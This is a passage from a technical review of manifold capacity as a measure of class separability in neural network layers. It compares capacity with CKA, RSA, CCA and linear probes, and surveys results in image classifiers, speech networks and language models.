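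The researchers also used balls to separate the effects of dimension and radius. When they used each layer's measured dimension but kept the radius at its pixel value, the balls' capacity was 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. When they used the measured radius but kept the dimension at its pixel value, capacity improved only slightly. The approximation gives a similar result. At a dimension of 20, which is typical of AlexNet's last feature layer, capacity with a radius of 1.4 is 59% of capacity with a radius of 0.8.

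Finally, they moved the centres to random positions without changing the shapes of the classes. This raised capacity, most of all in the early layers, where the centres were most correlated. Correlated centres therefore make random dichotomies harder to separate. In all three experiments they edited stored activations, so the results show what determines capacity in a layer but not how training produces the layer's geometry.

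### Correlated classes

The 2017 theory of Chung and colleagues assumed that the centres and directions of variation of different classes are independent and random. It also assumed random labels, a single hyperplane readout, and very large numbers of both classes and dimensions. Real classes violate the independence assumption. The AlexNet study corrects for correlations between centres, but the correction works only if those correlations are confined to a few directions.

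*Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) derives a capacity formula that takes the correlations as an input. Like the original formula, it finds the allowed V closest to a random T. But the random vectors of different classes are now correlated, and the distance between V and T is adjusted for those correlations.

The result is simple for balls. If ψ is the correlation between any two centres and λ is the correlation between corresponding directions of variation, the capacity is the same as for uncorrelated balls with a radius of

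$$R'=R\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\psi}}.$$

Correlated centres therefore have the same effect as larger classes, and correlated directions of variation have the same effect as smaller ones. With R = 0.8, D = 20 and ψ = 0.36, R′ is 1, and the approximate capacity falls from 0.128 to 0.100. If the directions are also correlated, with λ = 0.36, the two effects cancel.

Correlated centres lower capacity because a random dichotomy puts about half the classes on each side, while a component that all the centres share pushes every class towards the same side. Only the remaining part of each centre helps to separate the classes, and its length is a fraction √(1 − ψ) of the centre's length.

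For the same reason, a high centre correlation doesn't always lower capacity. Suppose the centres are uncorrelated and have length 1, and we add the same perpendicular vector of length 0.75 to every activation. The centres now have length 1.25 and a correlation of 0.36, and the radius relative to centre length falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The formula still gives an R′ of 0.8, so the capacity hasn't changed. Centre correlation is therefore meaningful only together with the radius, or after removing the shared component.

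Wakhloo and colleagues tested their formula on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without class labels. In its later layers, removing a few shared directions gave a capacity estimate that was considerably too high, while the new formula stayed close to the simulated capacity. They used few inputs per class to keep the simulation feasible.

### Readouts that use context

Another extension, in *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (Mignacco, Chou and Chung, 2025), replaces the single hyperplane with readouts that can also use information about context. Such readouts can separate classes that no single hyperplane can. In the four-point square, whose classes occupy opposite corners, the context could be the first unit's activation. A horizontal line at ½ then separates the classes in each context, with class A below the line when the first unit is 0 and above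 it when the first unit is 1.

The capacity of this kind of readout depends on which contexts the readout can distinguish, so it doesn't measure linear separability and isn't comparable with the values for a single hyperplane.

### GLUE and the utility term

In *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed GLUE for neural recordings, where classes are rarely independent. They applied it to more than seven data sets from several species and found that representations untangle along the cortical hierarchy, during learning and as neural activity unfolds.

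GLUE finds the anchor points of all the classes together for each random vector t and dichotomy y. Let S be a matrix with one row per class, containing the class's anchor point multiplied by its label. Each anchor point is the sum of the class's average anchor point, which serves as its centre, and a displacement from it. S is therefore the sum of a matrix of centres S₀ and a matrix of displacements S₁. Chou and colleagues define three quantities in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*:

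$$\begin{aligned}
a&=(St)^{\top}(SS^{\top})^{\dagger}(St),\\
b&=(S_1t)^{\top}(S_1S_1^{\top})^{\dagger}(S_1t),\\
c&=(S_1t)^{\top}(S_0S_0^{\top}+S_1S_1^{\top})^{\dagger}(S_1t).
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol † denotes a pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that may not have one. The quantity a is the squared length of t's projection onto the space that the anchor points span, and b is the same for the displacements alone. In c, the centres also contribute to the scale on which the calculation measures the displacements. Averaging over t and y gives the effective dimension, radius and utility:

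$$D=\frac{\langle b\rangle}{P},\qquad R^2=\frac{\langle c\rangle}{\langle b-c\rangle},\qquad \Psi=\frac{\langle c\rangle}{\langle a\rangle}.$$

The critical dimension is then

$$N_{\mathrm{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

Without the utility Ψ, this formula is the ball approximation written in terms of the critical dimension. Including Ψ makes it an identity, because substituting the definitions cancels b and c and leaves ⟨a⟩, GLUE's expression for the critical dimension. The full formula therefore fits any data exactly, so its fit is not evidence that radius, dimension and utility are the right way to divide up the geometry.

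For uncorrelated balls, utility corrects the approximation. With R = 0.8 and D = 20, utility is about 0.93, which reduces the capacity from 0.128 to the exact value of 0.119. With R = 0.1 and D = 20, utility is about 0.2, which reduces the impossible value of 5 to about 1.0. Shrinking the classes by another factor of ten raises the capacity only to about 1.9, while utility drops to 0.004. Chou and colleagues therefore interpret low utility as excessive compression, meaning that the classes have shrunk with little gain in separability. In 28 ImageNet-trained networks, they measured utilities between 0.89 and 0.96 in the layer before the output, so the correction was small.

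In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou and colleagues use the approximation without utility, which replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. They also use the anchor points to measure three kinds of alignment between classes: centres with centres, displacements with displacements, and the centres of some classes with the displacements of others. Aligned centres lower capacity, but the relationship between capacity and centre-displacement alignment is more complicated.

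The theories sometimes attribute the same change in capacity to different causes. Suppose 50 classes all vary in the same ten directions. In GLUE, the average of b can't exceed 10, because all the displacements lie in the same ten-dimensional space, so the effective dimension is at most 10/50, or 0.2. In Wakhloo and colleagues' formula, the dimension stays at 10 and the shared directions appear as a smaller radius. Both describe the same gain in separability, so a statement such as "most of the improvement came from lower dimension" depends on the definitions, even when the capacity itself does not.

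### How far capacity connects the other measures

Capacity is closest to a linear probe, because both depend on whether a separating hyperplane exists. But a probe tests one labelling in the full layer, while capacity averages over many labellings in fewer dimensions. Capacity can therefore still rank layers when every probe is perfect on all of them.

The centre correlation also uses some of the information in an RSA table. If researchers average the activations in each class and fill the table with one minus the cosine between each pair of class averages, the centre correlation is the average absolute value of those cosines. With 50 classes, it reduces 1,225 cosines to one number, so a layer that groups animals together and a layer that groups objects by colour could have the same centre correlation but very different tables.

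Bending affects capacity only if it makes a class harder to separate. Chung and colleagues studied closed curves traced by one changing variable, such as an object's orientation. A curve that bends through 20 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and enlarging it doesn't change the angles between successive steps. But its manifold dimension is about 6 when the curve is small compared with its distance from the origin, and approaches 20 when it is large. Bending therefore matters much more for large classes than for small ones. This may be one reason accurate image classifiers can increase curvature and still make classes easier to separate.

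Capacity thus provides much of the concrete connection that Stephenson and colleagues found missing, at least for random dichotomies, but it uses its own definitions of size and dimension. Neither the participation ratio nor an average angle can replace D in the formula, so a published curvature or dimension profile can't be converted into a capacity.

Capacity also can't replace the measures that compare two networks input by input, because it treats each class as a set of points without regard to which image produced which point. Suppose a second network has the same points for each class as the first, but with the images within each class shuffled. The capacity, radius, dimension and centre correlation would be identical, yet an RSA comparison of the images in one class would typically give a correlation near zero. The capacity for random dichotomies would also stay the same if whole classes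 were swapped, with cats where the first network has teapots. But capacity doesn't require the two systems to have seen the same inputs, so it can compare a network and a brain that were tested on different images.

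## Can the measures disagree about the same representation?

The measures can disagree even on four points in a plane. One change to these points leaves the classes exactly as separable as before but lowers linear CKA to 0.71. Another makes the classes inseparable but leaves linear CKA at almost 1.

### Three versions of the same two classes

Representation A has two units. Class one is the line segment from (1,−1) to (1,1), and class two is the segment from (−1,−1) to (−1,1). Representation B multiplies the second unit's activations by ten, which makes the segments ten times as long but keeps the gap between them the same. Representation C is B without its first unit, so both classes cover the same interval, from −10 to 10.

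Some measures need only one representation at a time:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Curvature of each class | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Intrinsic dimension of each class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio of the four end points | 2 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Angle to the labels, from linear CKA | 45° | 89.4° | 90° |
| Chance of separability on a random line | 50% | 6% | 0% |

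The vertical line through the origin separates the classes in both A and B, and the nearest points are 1 away from it in both, so a linear probe doesn't distinguish A from B. Curvature doesn't distinguish any of the three, because a segment is straight at any length. The angle to the labels, which Lange and colleagues use as the distance for paths through a network, is almost the same for B and C, although a linear probe classifies B perfectly but performs at chance on C.

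The other measures compare two representations, here using the four end points:

| Measure | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.99995 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation of distances | 0.50 | 0.99999 |
| RSA, Spearman correlation of distances | 0.87 | 0.87 |

### Stretching an axis

B is an invertible linear function of A, so both canonical correlations are 1. To check CKA, let u = (1, 1, −1, −1) be the first unit's activations in A and v = (1, −1, 1, −1) the second's. These vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The tables of inner products are uuᵀ + vvᵀ for A, uuᵀ + 100vvᵀ for B and 100vvᵀ for C, which gives

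$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{1+100}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{1+100^2}}\approx0.714,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(B,C)=\frac{100}{\sqrt{1+100^2}}\approx0.99995.$$

RSA correlates the pairwise distances in A with those in B. The six distances in A are four sides of length 2 and two diagonals of 2.83. In B, two of the sides are still 2, but the other two are 20 and the diagonals are 20.1. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is 0.50, but the Spearman correlation is 0.87. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines RSA with the Spearman correlation in its appendix on similarity measures.

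The Spearman correlation is below 1 only because the four sides of A are tied. If A's segments were 1% longer, its distances would be in the same order as B's and the correlation would be 1, but CKA would still be 0.72. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves more generally that two representations can have all their distances in the same order and still have a low CKA score.

CKA and RSA can't show whether a stretch makes the classes easier or harder to separate. If we stretch the first axis of A tenfold instead of the second, CKA and RSA are still 0.71 and 0.50. But the classes are now ten times as far apart, and the chance that they stay separable on a random line rises from 50% to 94%, whereas stretching the second axis lowered it to 6%. The two stretches differ only in how they relate to the labels, which neither measure uses.

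A large change in CKA is also possible without any stretch. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, move one class parallel to the separating hyperplane, so that the same hyperplane still works with the same margins. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and edited representations approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\langle\lVert x\rVert^2\rangle}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}},$$

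where ρ is the fraction of points left in place, m is their mean, and PR is the participation ratio of the original, centred points x. Moving class two of A far up the second axis gives 1 × ½ × √2, or 0.71.

The same formula covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, CKA approaches 0.001 as one point, initially at a typical distance from the mean, moves extremely far away in one representation. This happens even if the other 9,999 points are identical in the two representations. Dominant inputs do occur in practice. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced blocks of high CKA between late layers of large networks to a few such inputs.

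A network can also replace A's second unit with 100 identical copies, which gives the equivalent of B, without changing what it computes. *Contravariance Theory* points out that the next layer can divide its original weight on that unit equally among the copies, so its total input stays the same. A low RSA score therefore doesn't show that two networks compute different functions.

### Removing the axis that separates the classes

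Going from B to C removes the only unit that distinguishes the classes. Each end point of class one then coincides with an end point of class two, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better than 50% accuracy. CKA hardly changes because the removed unit accounted for only 1/101 of B's variance.

With its usual cut-off of 99% of the variance, SVCCA discards B's first unit before the comparison starts, because the second unit carries 99.01%. SVCCA then compares A with what is effectively C and still gives a score of 1, because the one remaining direction matches a direction in A.

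The CCA scores for B and C depend on how we treat B's unmatched direction. If we average over the smaller representation's directions, as Kornblith and colleagues do, the scores are 1. If we count the unmatched direction as a correlation of zero, plain CCA falls to 0.5, but projection-weighted CCA falls only to 0.91 because it gives the long axis more weight.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a similar test on BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained a linear probe on the remaining directions to predict a text's sentiment. They counted a change as detectable by a measure once it was larger, on that measure, than the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

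| Measure | Directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe was 80% accurate on the full layer, against 50% for chance. CKA missed the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over chance, although this loss was much more gradual than in the example because BERT spreads information about sentiment over many directions. Projection-weighted CCA registered the change earliest, but it was also the most sensitive to the random seed. By this measure, layer 7 of one model was less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer of its own model. A measure that doesn't use labels can't distinguish low-variance directions that carry the label, where sensitivity is useful, from those that carry noise, where it is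 a drawback.

### Why capacity changes when separability does not

An invertible linear map M leaves separability unchanged because a readout can adjust its weights to compensate.

Manifold capacity depends on separability after a random projection, which restricts the available weights. Let Π be the matrix that projects onto n random directions. A readout with weights a then gives

$$a\cdot(\Pi Mx)=(M^{\top}\Pi^{\top}a)\cdot x.$$

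The transformed classes are therefore separable after projection exactly when some weight vector of the form MᵀΠᵀa separates the original ones. These weight vectors make up an n-dimensional subspace. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) defines the projection using the first n columns of a uniformly random orthogonal matrix, so without M every n-dimensional subspace is equally likely. This remains true if M is a rotation, so the probability of separability is the same. Uniform rescaling leaves each subspace unchanged. But stretching along one axis tilts the subspaces towards that axis, which can change the probability of separability and hence the capacity.

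In the example, a random line at angle θ to the first axis turns the classes into two intervals, centred at cos θ and −cos θ. If R is half the length of each segment, each interval extends R|sin θ| to either side of its centre. The intervals don't overlap when |cos θ| is greater than R|sin θ|, so

$$p(R)=\frac2\pi\arctan\frac1R.$$

This is 50% for A, where R = 1, and 6.3% for B, where R = 10. Chou and colleagues use a threshold of at least 50% in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, which gives a critical dimension of 1 for A and 2 for B.

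A stretch can change capacity only if the classes are more than single points. If every class is a single point and the points are in general position, Cover's theorem gives a capacity of 2 before and after any invertible map.

Whether this sensitivity is an advantage depends on how the readout finds its weights. Suppose a classifier learns from one example per class, the top of class one and the bottom of class two, and places its boundary halfway between them. In A, this boundary classifies every point correctly except the two remaining end points, which lie on it. In B, the boundary is nearly horizontal and classifies only 50.5% of the points on the segments correctly. With examples from both ends of each segment, a maximum-margin classifier would separate the classes perfectly in both representations.

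A similar disagreement occurs in trained networks. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues trained two-layer networks at five settings that control how much the hidden layer changes during training. Test accuracy was nearly identical at all five. Critical dimension ranked the settings correctly throughout training, with lower values where the hidden layer learned more. CKA between the representation and the labels ranked them wrongly in some cases. Calling a ranking correct assumes that these settings are a fair measure of how much the network learned about the task.

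### From two segments to many

Two classes are too few for a meaningful capacity, which describes a large number of classes. When each segment has its own random centre and direction, the capacity is the same as for the earlier two-point classes, because the convex hulls are the same. If R is half a segment's length relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, then

$$\frac1\alpha=\frac32-p(R),$$

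so the same angle determines both the capacity and the chance of separability on a random line.

In their solution for segments, Chung and colleagues also give the position of each segment relative to the best separating hyperplane at capacity:

| Half-length R | Clear of the hyperplane | Touching it at one end | Lying flat in it | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 |
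| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| 10 | 3% | 50% | 47% | 0.70 |
| Unbounded | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |

On average, a segment that touches the hyperplane at one end uses up one dimension, and one that lies flat in it uses up two. At R = 10, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.47 × 2, or about 1.44 dimensions per class, so the capacity is about 0.70 classes per dimension. Lengthening the segments lowers the capacity because some that were clear of the hyperplane must then lie flat in it. With 4,096 units, increasing R from 1 to 10 reduces the number of separable classes from 4,096 to about 2,850.

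The manifold dimension is 1 at both lengths, while the manifold radius rises from 0.90 to 7.5. Under capacity theory, the increase in radius therefore accounts for all of the lost capacity. Neither a perfect probe score nor a CKA of 0.71 could show this.

The loss also depends on the segments having different directions. For 100 very long segments, the critical dimension would be about 150 if their directions were unrelated, but only about 51 if they were all parallel, like the two segments in B.

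### Inputs and invariances

The table lists what each measure needs and which changes to the activations never affect it. A shift adds the same vector to every activation vector, and a scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number. The entries for separability, probes and capacity assume a hyperplane with an adjustable offset.

| Measure | Input | Class labels | Unchanged by |
|---|---|---|---|
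| Linear separability, yes or no | One representation | Yes | Shift, any invertible linear map |
| Linear probe with a penalty on its weights | One representation | Yes | Shift, rotation |
| CCA | Two representations of the same inputs | No | Shift, any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | Two representations of the same inputs | No | Shift, rotation, scaling, and other invertible maps that keep the same subspace |
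| Projection-weighted CCA | Two representations of the same inputs | No | Shift, scaling |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and a correlation | Two representations of the same inputs | No | Shift, rotation, scaling |
| Linear CKA | Two representations of the same inputs | No | Shift, rotation, scaling |
| Discrete curvature | One representation of an ordered sequence | No | Shift, rotation, scaling |
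| Participation ratio | One representation | No | Shift, rotation, scaling |
| Manifold capacity | One representation, grouped into classes | For grouping only; the sides are random | Shift, rotation, scaling |

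## How does capacity change across the layers of trained networks?

Manifold capacity usually rises with depth for the classes a network has to distinguish to produce its output, but it can fall for other classes. In image classifiers, most of the rise comes in the last few layers. In speech networks and language models, the same layers can make one set of classes easier to separate and another set harder.

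### Photographs in image classifiers

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* measured capacity in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for two kinds of class: ImageNet categories and smooth classes, each made by distorting a single photograph. The researchers took 50 ImageNet categories at a time, using either all the images in each category or only the 10% classified most confidently. For the smooth classes, they used 128 photographs when varying one direction of distortion and 64 when varying two.

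For the confidently classified images in AlexNet, manifold dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the output, and manifold radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Under the ball approximation, these changes raise capacity nearly sevenfold.

As a control, the researchers passed the same images through an untrained AlexNet, where capacity and geometry hardly improved across the layers. In a second control, they kept the trained network but shuffled the images among the categories. The shuffled groups had about the same capacity, radius and dimension in every layer, and these values were close to those of the real categories in raw pixels. In raw pixels, then, a real category is about as hard to separate from the rest as a random group of images.

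VGG-16 reached a higher capacity than AlexNet in its last layers, and residual networks reached a higher capacity still, in line with their better accuracy on ImageNet. From pixels to the last layer, capacity grew most for smooth classes with strong distortions, by a factor of almost 100.

The radius of the ImageNet categories shrank at a roughly constant rate through the network, while the radius of smooth classes shrank mainly in the first layer and in the fully connected layers at the end. The dimension of shifted images also dropped sharply just after the pixel layer, probably because a convolution applies the same filters at every position and can average out small shifts. For both kinds of class, the dimension rose in some intermediate layers before it fell. The correlation between class centres decreased with depth in the trained AlexNet but stayed high in the untrained one.

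### Why most of the rise comes late

Capacity rose only modestly through most of each network and then considerably, typically after the last block of convolutions. This pattern was even clearer in residual networks. Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50 improved earlier, with about 70% of the total fall in error achieved by the end of block 13 of 16. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the probes distinguished 1,000 classes using pooled activations, whereas the capacity study used 50 classes and randomly chosen units.

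Part of the difference is arithmetic. Capacity is roughly (1 + R⁻²)/D, so equal reductions in radius and dimension have a larger effect when both are already small. Suppose that AlexNet's radius and dimension fell in three equal steps:

| Stage | Radius R | Dimension D | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.4 | 80 | 0.019 |
| After step 1 | 1.2 | 60 | 0.028 |
| After step 2 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.050 |
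| After step 3 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.128 |

The last step accounts for 72% of the total rise, although it changes the geometry no more than the other two steps. Capacity can therefore rise late even when the geometry changes steadily across the layers. The AlexNet study likewise attributes the late rise to the gradual improvement of several factors.

Another part of the explanation is that capacity in early layers is close to the value for unstructured points. Mignacco and colleagues argue that a single hyperplane is too simple a readout to detect changes in these layers. In one version of their context-dependent readout, K fixed hyperplanes divide the activation space into up to 2^K regions, each with its own linear classifier. For random points, this raises the maximum capacity from 2 to 2^(K+1), so two hyperplanes give a maximum of 8.

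With this readout, capacity increased with depth even in the early layers of a deep network. Those layers were therefore rearranging the classes in a way that several linear classifiers together could use but a single one could not. A linear probe is intermediate between these two measures, because it uses one hyperplane per pair of classes but can improve when only a few more inputs fall on the correct side.

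### What ReLU and pooling do

The AlexNet study also measured the classes before and after individual operations in AlexNet and VGG-16. ReLU and max pooling had partly opposite effects:

| Operation | Manifold radius | Manifold dimension | Centre correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Usually falls | Usually rises | Usually falls |
| Max pooling | Falls | Falls | Usually rises |
| Convolution and ReLU, then pooling | Tends to fall | Tends to fall | Falls |
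| Fully connected layer, then ReLU | Falls | Falls | Can rise |

ReLU tends to produce sparser activity that spreads over more dimensions. Max pooling removes some variation within a class but also blurs spatial detail, which probably makes the class centres more alike.

Convolutions and fully connected layers had no consistent effect on capacity by themselves, since their weighted sums can raise or lower it depending on the weights. This helps to explain why capacity barely increased in the untrained control. An untrained AlexNet applies the same operations in the same order, but their opposing effects nearly cancel.

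ReLU and pooling each help in one respect and hurt in another, and a network needs both to reduce all three quantities. A probe before and after each operation would not reveal this, because it would show only whether the classes became easier to read out.

### Words and speakers in speech networks

Stephenson and colleagues used capacity to study two kinds of speech network. They trained a convolutional network to recognise either words or speakers in two-second recordings. The other network, Deep Speech 2, transcribes speech letter by letter. It has two convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers, which carry information from one moment to the next. For the analysis, they used only recordings that had not been used in training.

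| Network | Class | Number of classes | Samples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Word | 50 | 50, each from a different speaker |
| Convolutional | Speaker | 50 | 50, each a different word |
| Deep Speech 2 | Word | 50 | 20, each from a different speaker |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speaker | 50 | 20 utterances |

The capacity of word classes rose in the later layers of both networks, as the classes' radius and dimension fell. It did not rise in untrained copies, or in a convolutional network trained to recognise speakers. Deep Speech 2 never received labels for whole words, so a network can make classes more separable without labels for them if they are useful for its task. In Deep Speech 2's final layers, words were much more separable than phonemes, the sounds that make up words. This may be because English spelling depends on the whole word, as silent letters show.

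The capacity of speaker classes, by contrast, fell with depth in the convolutional network trained on words and ended below its level in the untrained network. In Deep Speech 2, speaker capacity fell only in the recurrent layers. When Stephenson and colleagues trained the same convolutional architecture to recognise speakers, speaker capacity rose in the later layers. The capacity of the same classes can therefore rise or fall with depth, depending on what the network has learned to do.

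Speaker classes became harder to separate because their manifold dimension increased. Their radius stayed the same, and the fall in their centre correlation would normally make separation easier. Lower capacity means only that separating the speakers takes more dimensions, so a probe with enough training data might still identify them. Stephenson and colleagues describe the result as a loss of speaker information, which is a stronger claim than lower capacity supports.

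In Deep Speech 2, word capacity depended on when in the recording it was measured, as well as on the layer. When Stephenson and colleagues combined activations from the whole recording, capacity reached 1.4 times the value for unstructured points. At the best single moment, near the spoken word, it reached 3.6 times that value. With 20 samples per class, these ratios correspond to capacities of 0.14 and 0.36. Far from the word, capacity was no higher than for unstructured points.

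In both networks, training also lowered the manifold dimension of each word class and raised the participation ratio of all the data together. Both can happen because a network can shrink each class while moving the classes into different directions. In the extreme case, where each of 50 classes has collapsed to a single point and the points lie on 50 perpendicular axes, equally far from the origin, each class has dimension zero, but the data together have a participation ratio of 49.

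*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) reports a similar combination in a transformer. During training, the whole representation expanded and the class centres moved apart. Individual classes became more concentrated in the later stages, and linear probes became more accurate. A rise in total dimension therefore does not mean that classes are becoming tangled.

### Visible and masked words in transformers

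In language models, how capacity changes across layers depends on whether the input includes the word being classified. In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, which learns by predicting words replaced with a mask symbol, as well as three BERT variants and the first GPT model. They grouped activations into 80 word classes, 33 part-of-speech classes, 61 classes of meaning and several other sets of classes, with 50 samples per class.

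When the word was masked, capacity for classes defined by the word itself rose from layer to layer, because BERT uses the context to predict the missing word. Capacity for parts of speech, meanings and named entities rose by similar proportions, although BERT was not trained on labels for them. These classes are useful intermediate results because identifying the missing word as a verb, for example, narrows down the possibilities. Capacity fell for classes based on a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, possibly because depth is a number and random dichotomies split its values without regard to order.

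When the word was visible, its class had the highest capacity in the embedding layer, where each word enters the model as a learned vector. Capacity then fell steeply as later layers mixed in information from neighbouring words. The capacity of part-of-speech classes also fell, but less. The probe study of token identity described earlier found a similar initial decline in more recent language models.

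Probes for parts of speech in BERT had shown a different pattern, in which accuracy on visible words rose with depth. Mamou and colleagues reproduced this rise when they trained linear classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%. When they trained on only 10%, accuracy fell with depth. The layers and labels were the same in both cases, so whether probe accuracy rises or falls with depth can depend on the amount of training data.

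They explain this with words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. In the embedding layer, both uses have nearly the same vector, so a hyperplane can hardly separate them. Later layers use context to separate the two uses, which helps a probe. But they also spread out the uses of each word and mix different words together, which lowers the capacity of part-of-speech classes overall. A probe with plenty of data can find the useful directions despite this spread, while a probe with little data probably relies more on identifying individual words.

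Two further experiments support this account. When Mamou and colleagues measured part-of-speech capacity using only words that occur with at least three different tags, it rose with depth, most strongly in the middle layers, even though the words were visible. When they trained BERT further to label parts of speech, capacity for those labels also rose across the layers for ordinary visible words. The capacity measurements therefore show that probe accuracy can rise while the overall arrangement becomes less favourable to a linear readout.

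### Where a network memorises random labels

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) used capacity to find the layers in which a network memorises. They randomised the labels of some CIFAR-100 training images, half of them in one experiment, and trained VGG-16 until it fitted nearly all the labels. They then measured capacity using 100 classes with 50 images each. Unstructured points in the same numbers have a capacity of 0.04.

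The mislabelled images can form classes in two ways, by their random training labels or by their true labels. Comparing these two groupings shows which one a layer favours, using exactly the same activations. Stephenson and colleagues did this at two stages of training:

| Stage | Grouped by random labels | Grouped by true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best test accuracy | Close to 0.04 in every layer | Rises with depth |
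| End of training | Rises abruptly in the last layers | Lower in the last layers than at the earlier stage |

In the first stage of training, the network grouped mislabelled images by what they showed, even though it was being trained to predict their random labels. By the end, the last few layers grouped them by those labels instead. The geometry of the early layers had hardly changed.

Using CCA, Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels differ most from one another in their later layers. A similarity score can't show how those layers group the images, but the two capacity curves show that one grouping replaces the other there, which helps explain the CCA result.

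Stephenson and colleagues tested this location directly by resetting the weights of one layer at a time to their values from earlier in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer restored more than 90% of the best test accuracy, even though the three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights. This is stronger evidence than the capacity curves because it shows that resetting one late layer largely reverses the harm.

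They also explained why the network learns the correct labels first. Let φ_β(x) be the activation of unit β in the layer before the output, and let w_αβ be its weight for class α. The part of the loss gradient that depends on the training labels is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{dep}}}{\partial w_{\alpha\beta}}=-\Bigl\langle P(\alpha\mid x)\,\bigl(\varphi_\beta(x)-\bar\varphi_\beta\bigr)\Bigr\rangle_x,$$

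where P(α|x) is 1 if image x has training label α and 0 otherwise, and φ̄_β is the unit's average activation over all images. If the images labelled α share a feature that activates the unit, their contributions add up. If their labels are random, their average activation is about the same as everyone else's, so the contributions cancel. The rest of the gradient is also close to zero at the start, because the untrained network gives every class nearly the same probability. Correctly labelled images therefore dominate early learning.

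The argument explains when memorisation happens better than it explains in which layers it happens. Early layers did receive a training signal, since their gradients stayed large until well after the network had memorised the labels. Stephenson and colleagues left open the question of why the change with depth is abrupt.

### Probe and dimension profiles of newer models

Most layer-by-layer studies of models newer than AlexNet, Deep Speech 2 and BERT report probe accuracy or dimension instead of capacity. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probed 16 language models and found that probe accuracy peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers in most of them, at a similar relative depth in small and large models. Accuracy peaked unusually early in two models, the 90-million-parameter Falcon-H1-Tiny and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1, so size alone doesn't determine where the peak occurs.

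*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) comes closer to measuring capacity because it limits the number of dimensions available to the readout. It examined DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Up to layer 11, a readout of geometric properties from eight dimensions did nearly as well as one from the full layer. From about layer 12, the gap widened. The last layers therefore needed more dimensions for the same kind of readout, which suggests that the readout became less efficient at greater depth. But the study chose its eight dimensions, whereas capacity uses random ones, so the result can't be converted into a capacity.

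Dimension profiles are even less useful as a substitute, because they ignore class labels and different measures can give opposite curves. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied TwoNN to six language models and found that intrinsic dimension rose to a peak of 19 to 22 and then fell towards the output. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the participation ratio in eight models and found it was lowest in the middle layers and rose towards the output. The papers used different models and texts, but the different measures could also contribute to the contrast, because a few directions with very high variance could keep the participation ratio low in the middle layers while the nearest-neighbour distances used by TwoNN still reflected many smaller directions.

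### How prompts change capacity

In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured capacity itself in two newer language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used sentences with three independent labels, for sentiment, topic and intent, each with five categories and 100 test sentences per category. For each label, they separated one category at a time from the other four, so their capacity values aren't comparable with those for random dichotomies of 50 classes.

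They compared instructions, which name the task and the possible answers, with demonstrations, which give solved examples. In each layer, they measured the average activation over the tokens of the test sentence and the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

In Llama, when representations were averaged over the sentence, demonstrations raised sentiment capacity in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12 of 32. Instructions had little effect there. Demonstrations helped nearly as much when they were labelled with meaningless letters or consistently wrong categories, so the improvement came mainly from seeing similar sentences. At the last token, instructions raised capacity from about layer 8 onwards, and demonstrations raised it further.

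Higher capacity did not always come with higher accuracy. With five or fewer demonstrations, the model was less accurate than with an instruction, even though its capacity was higher. Across different choices of five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, while capacity in the final layer barely changed. Accuracy can fall below the 20% expected from guessing because any answer outside the five categories counts as wrong.

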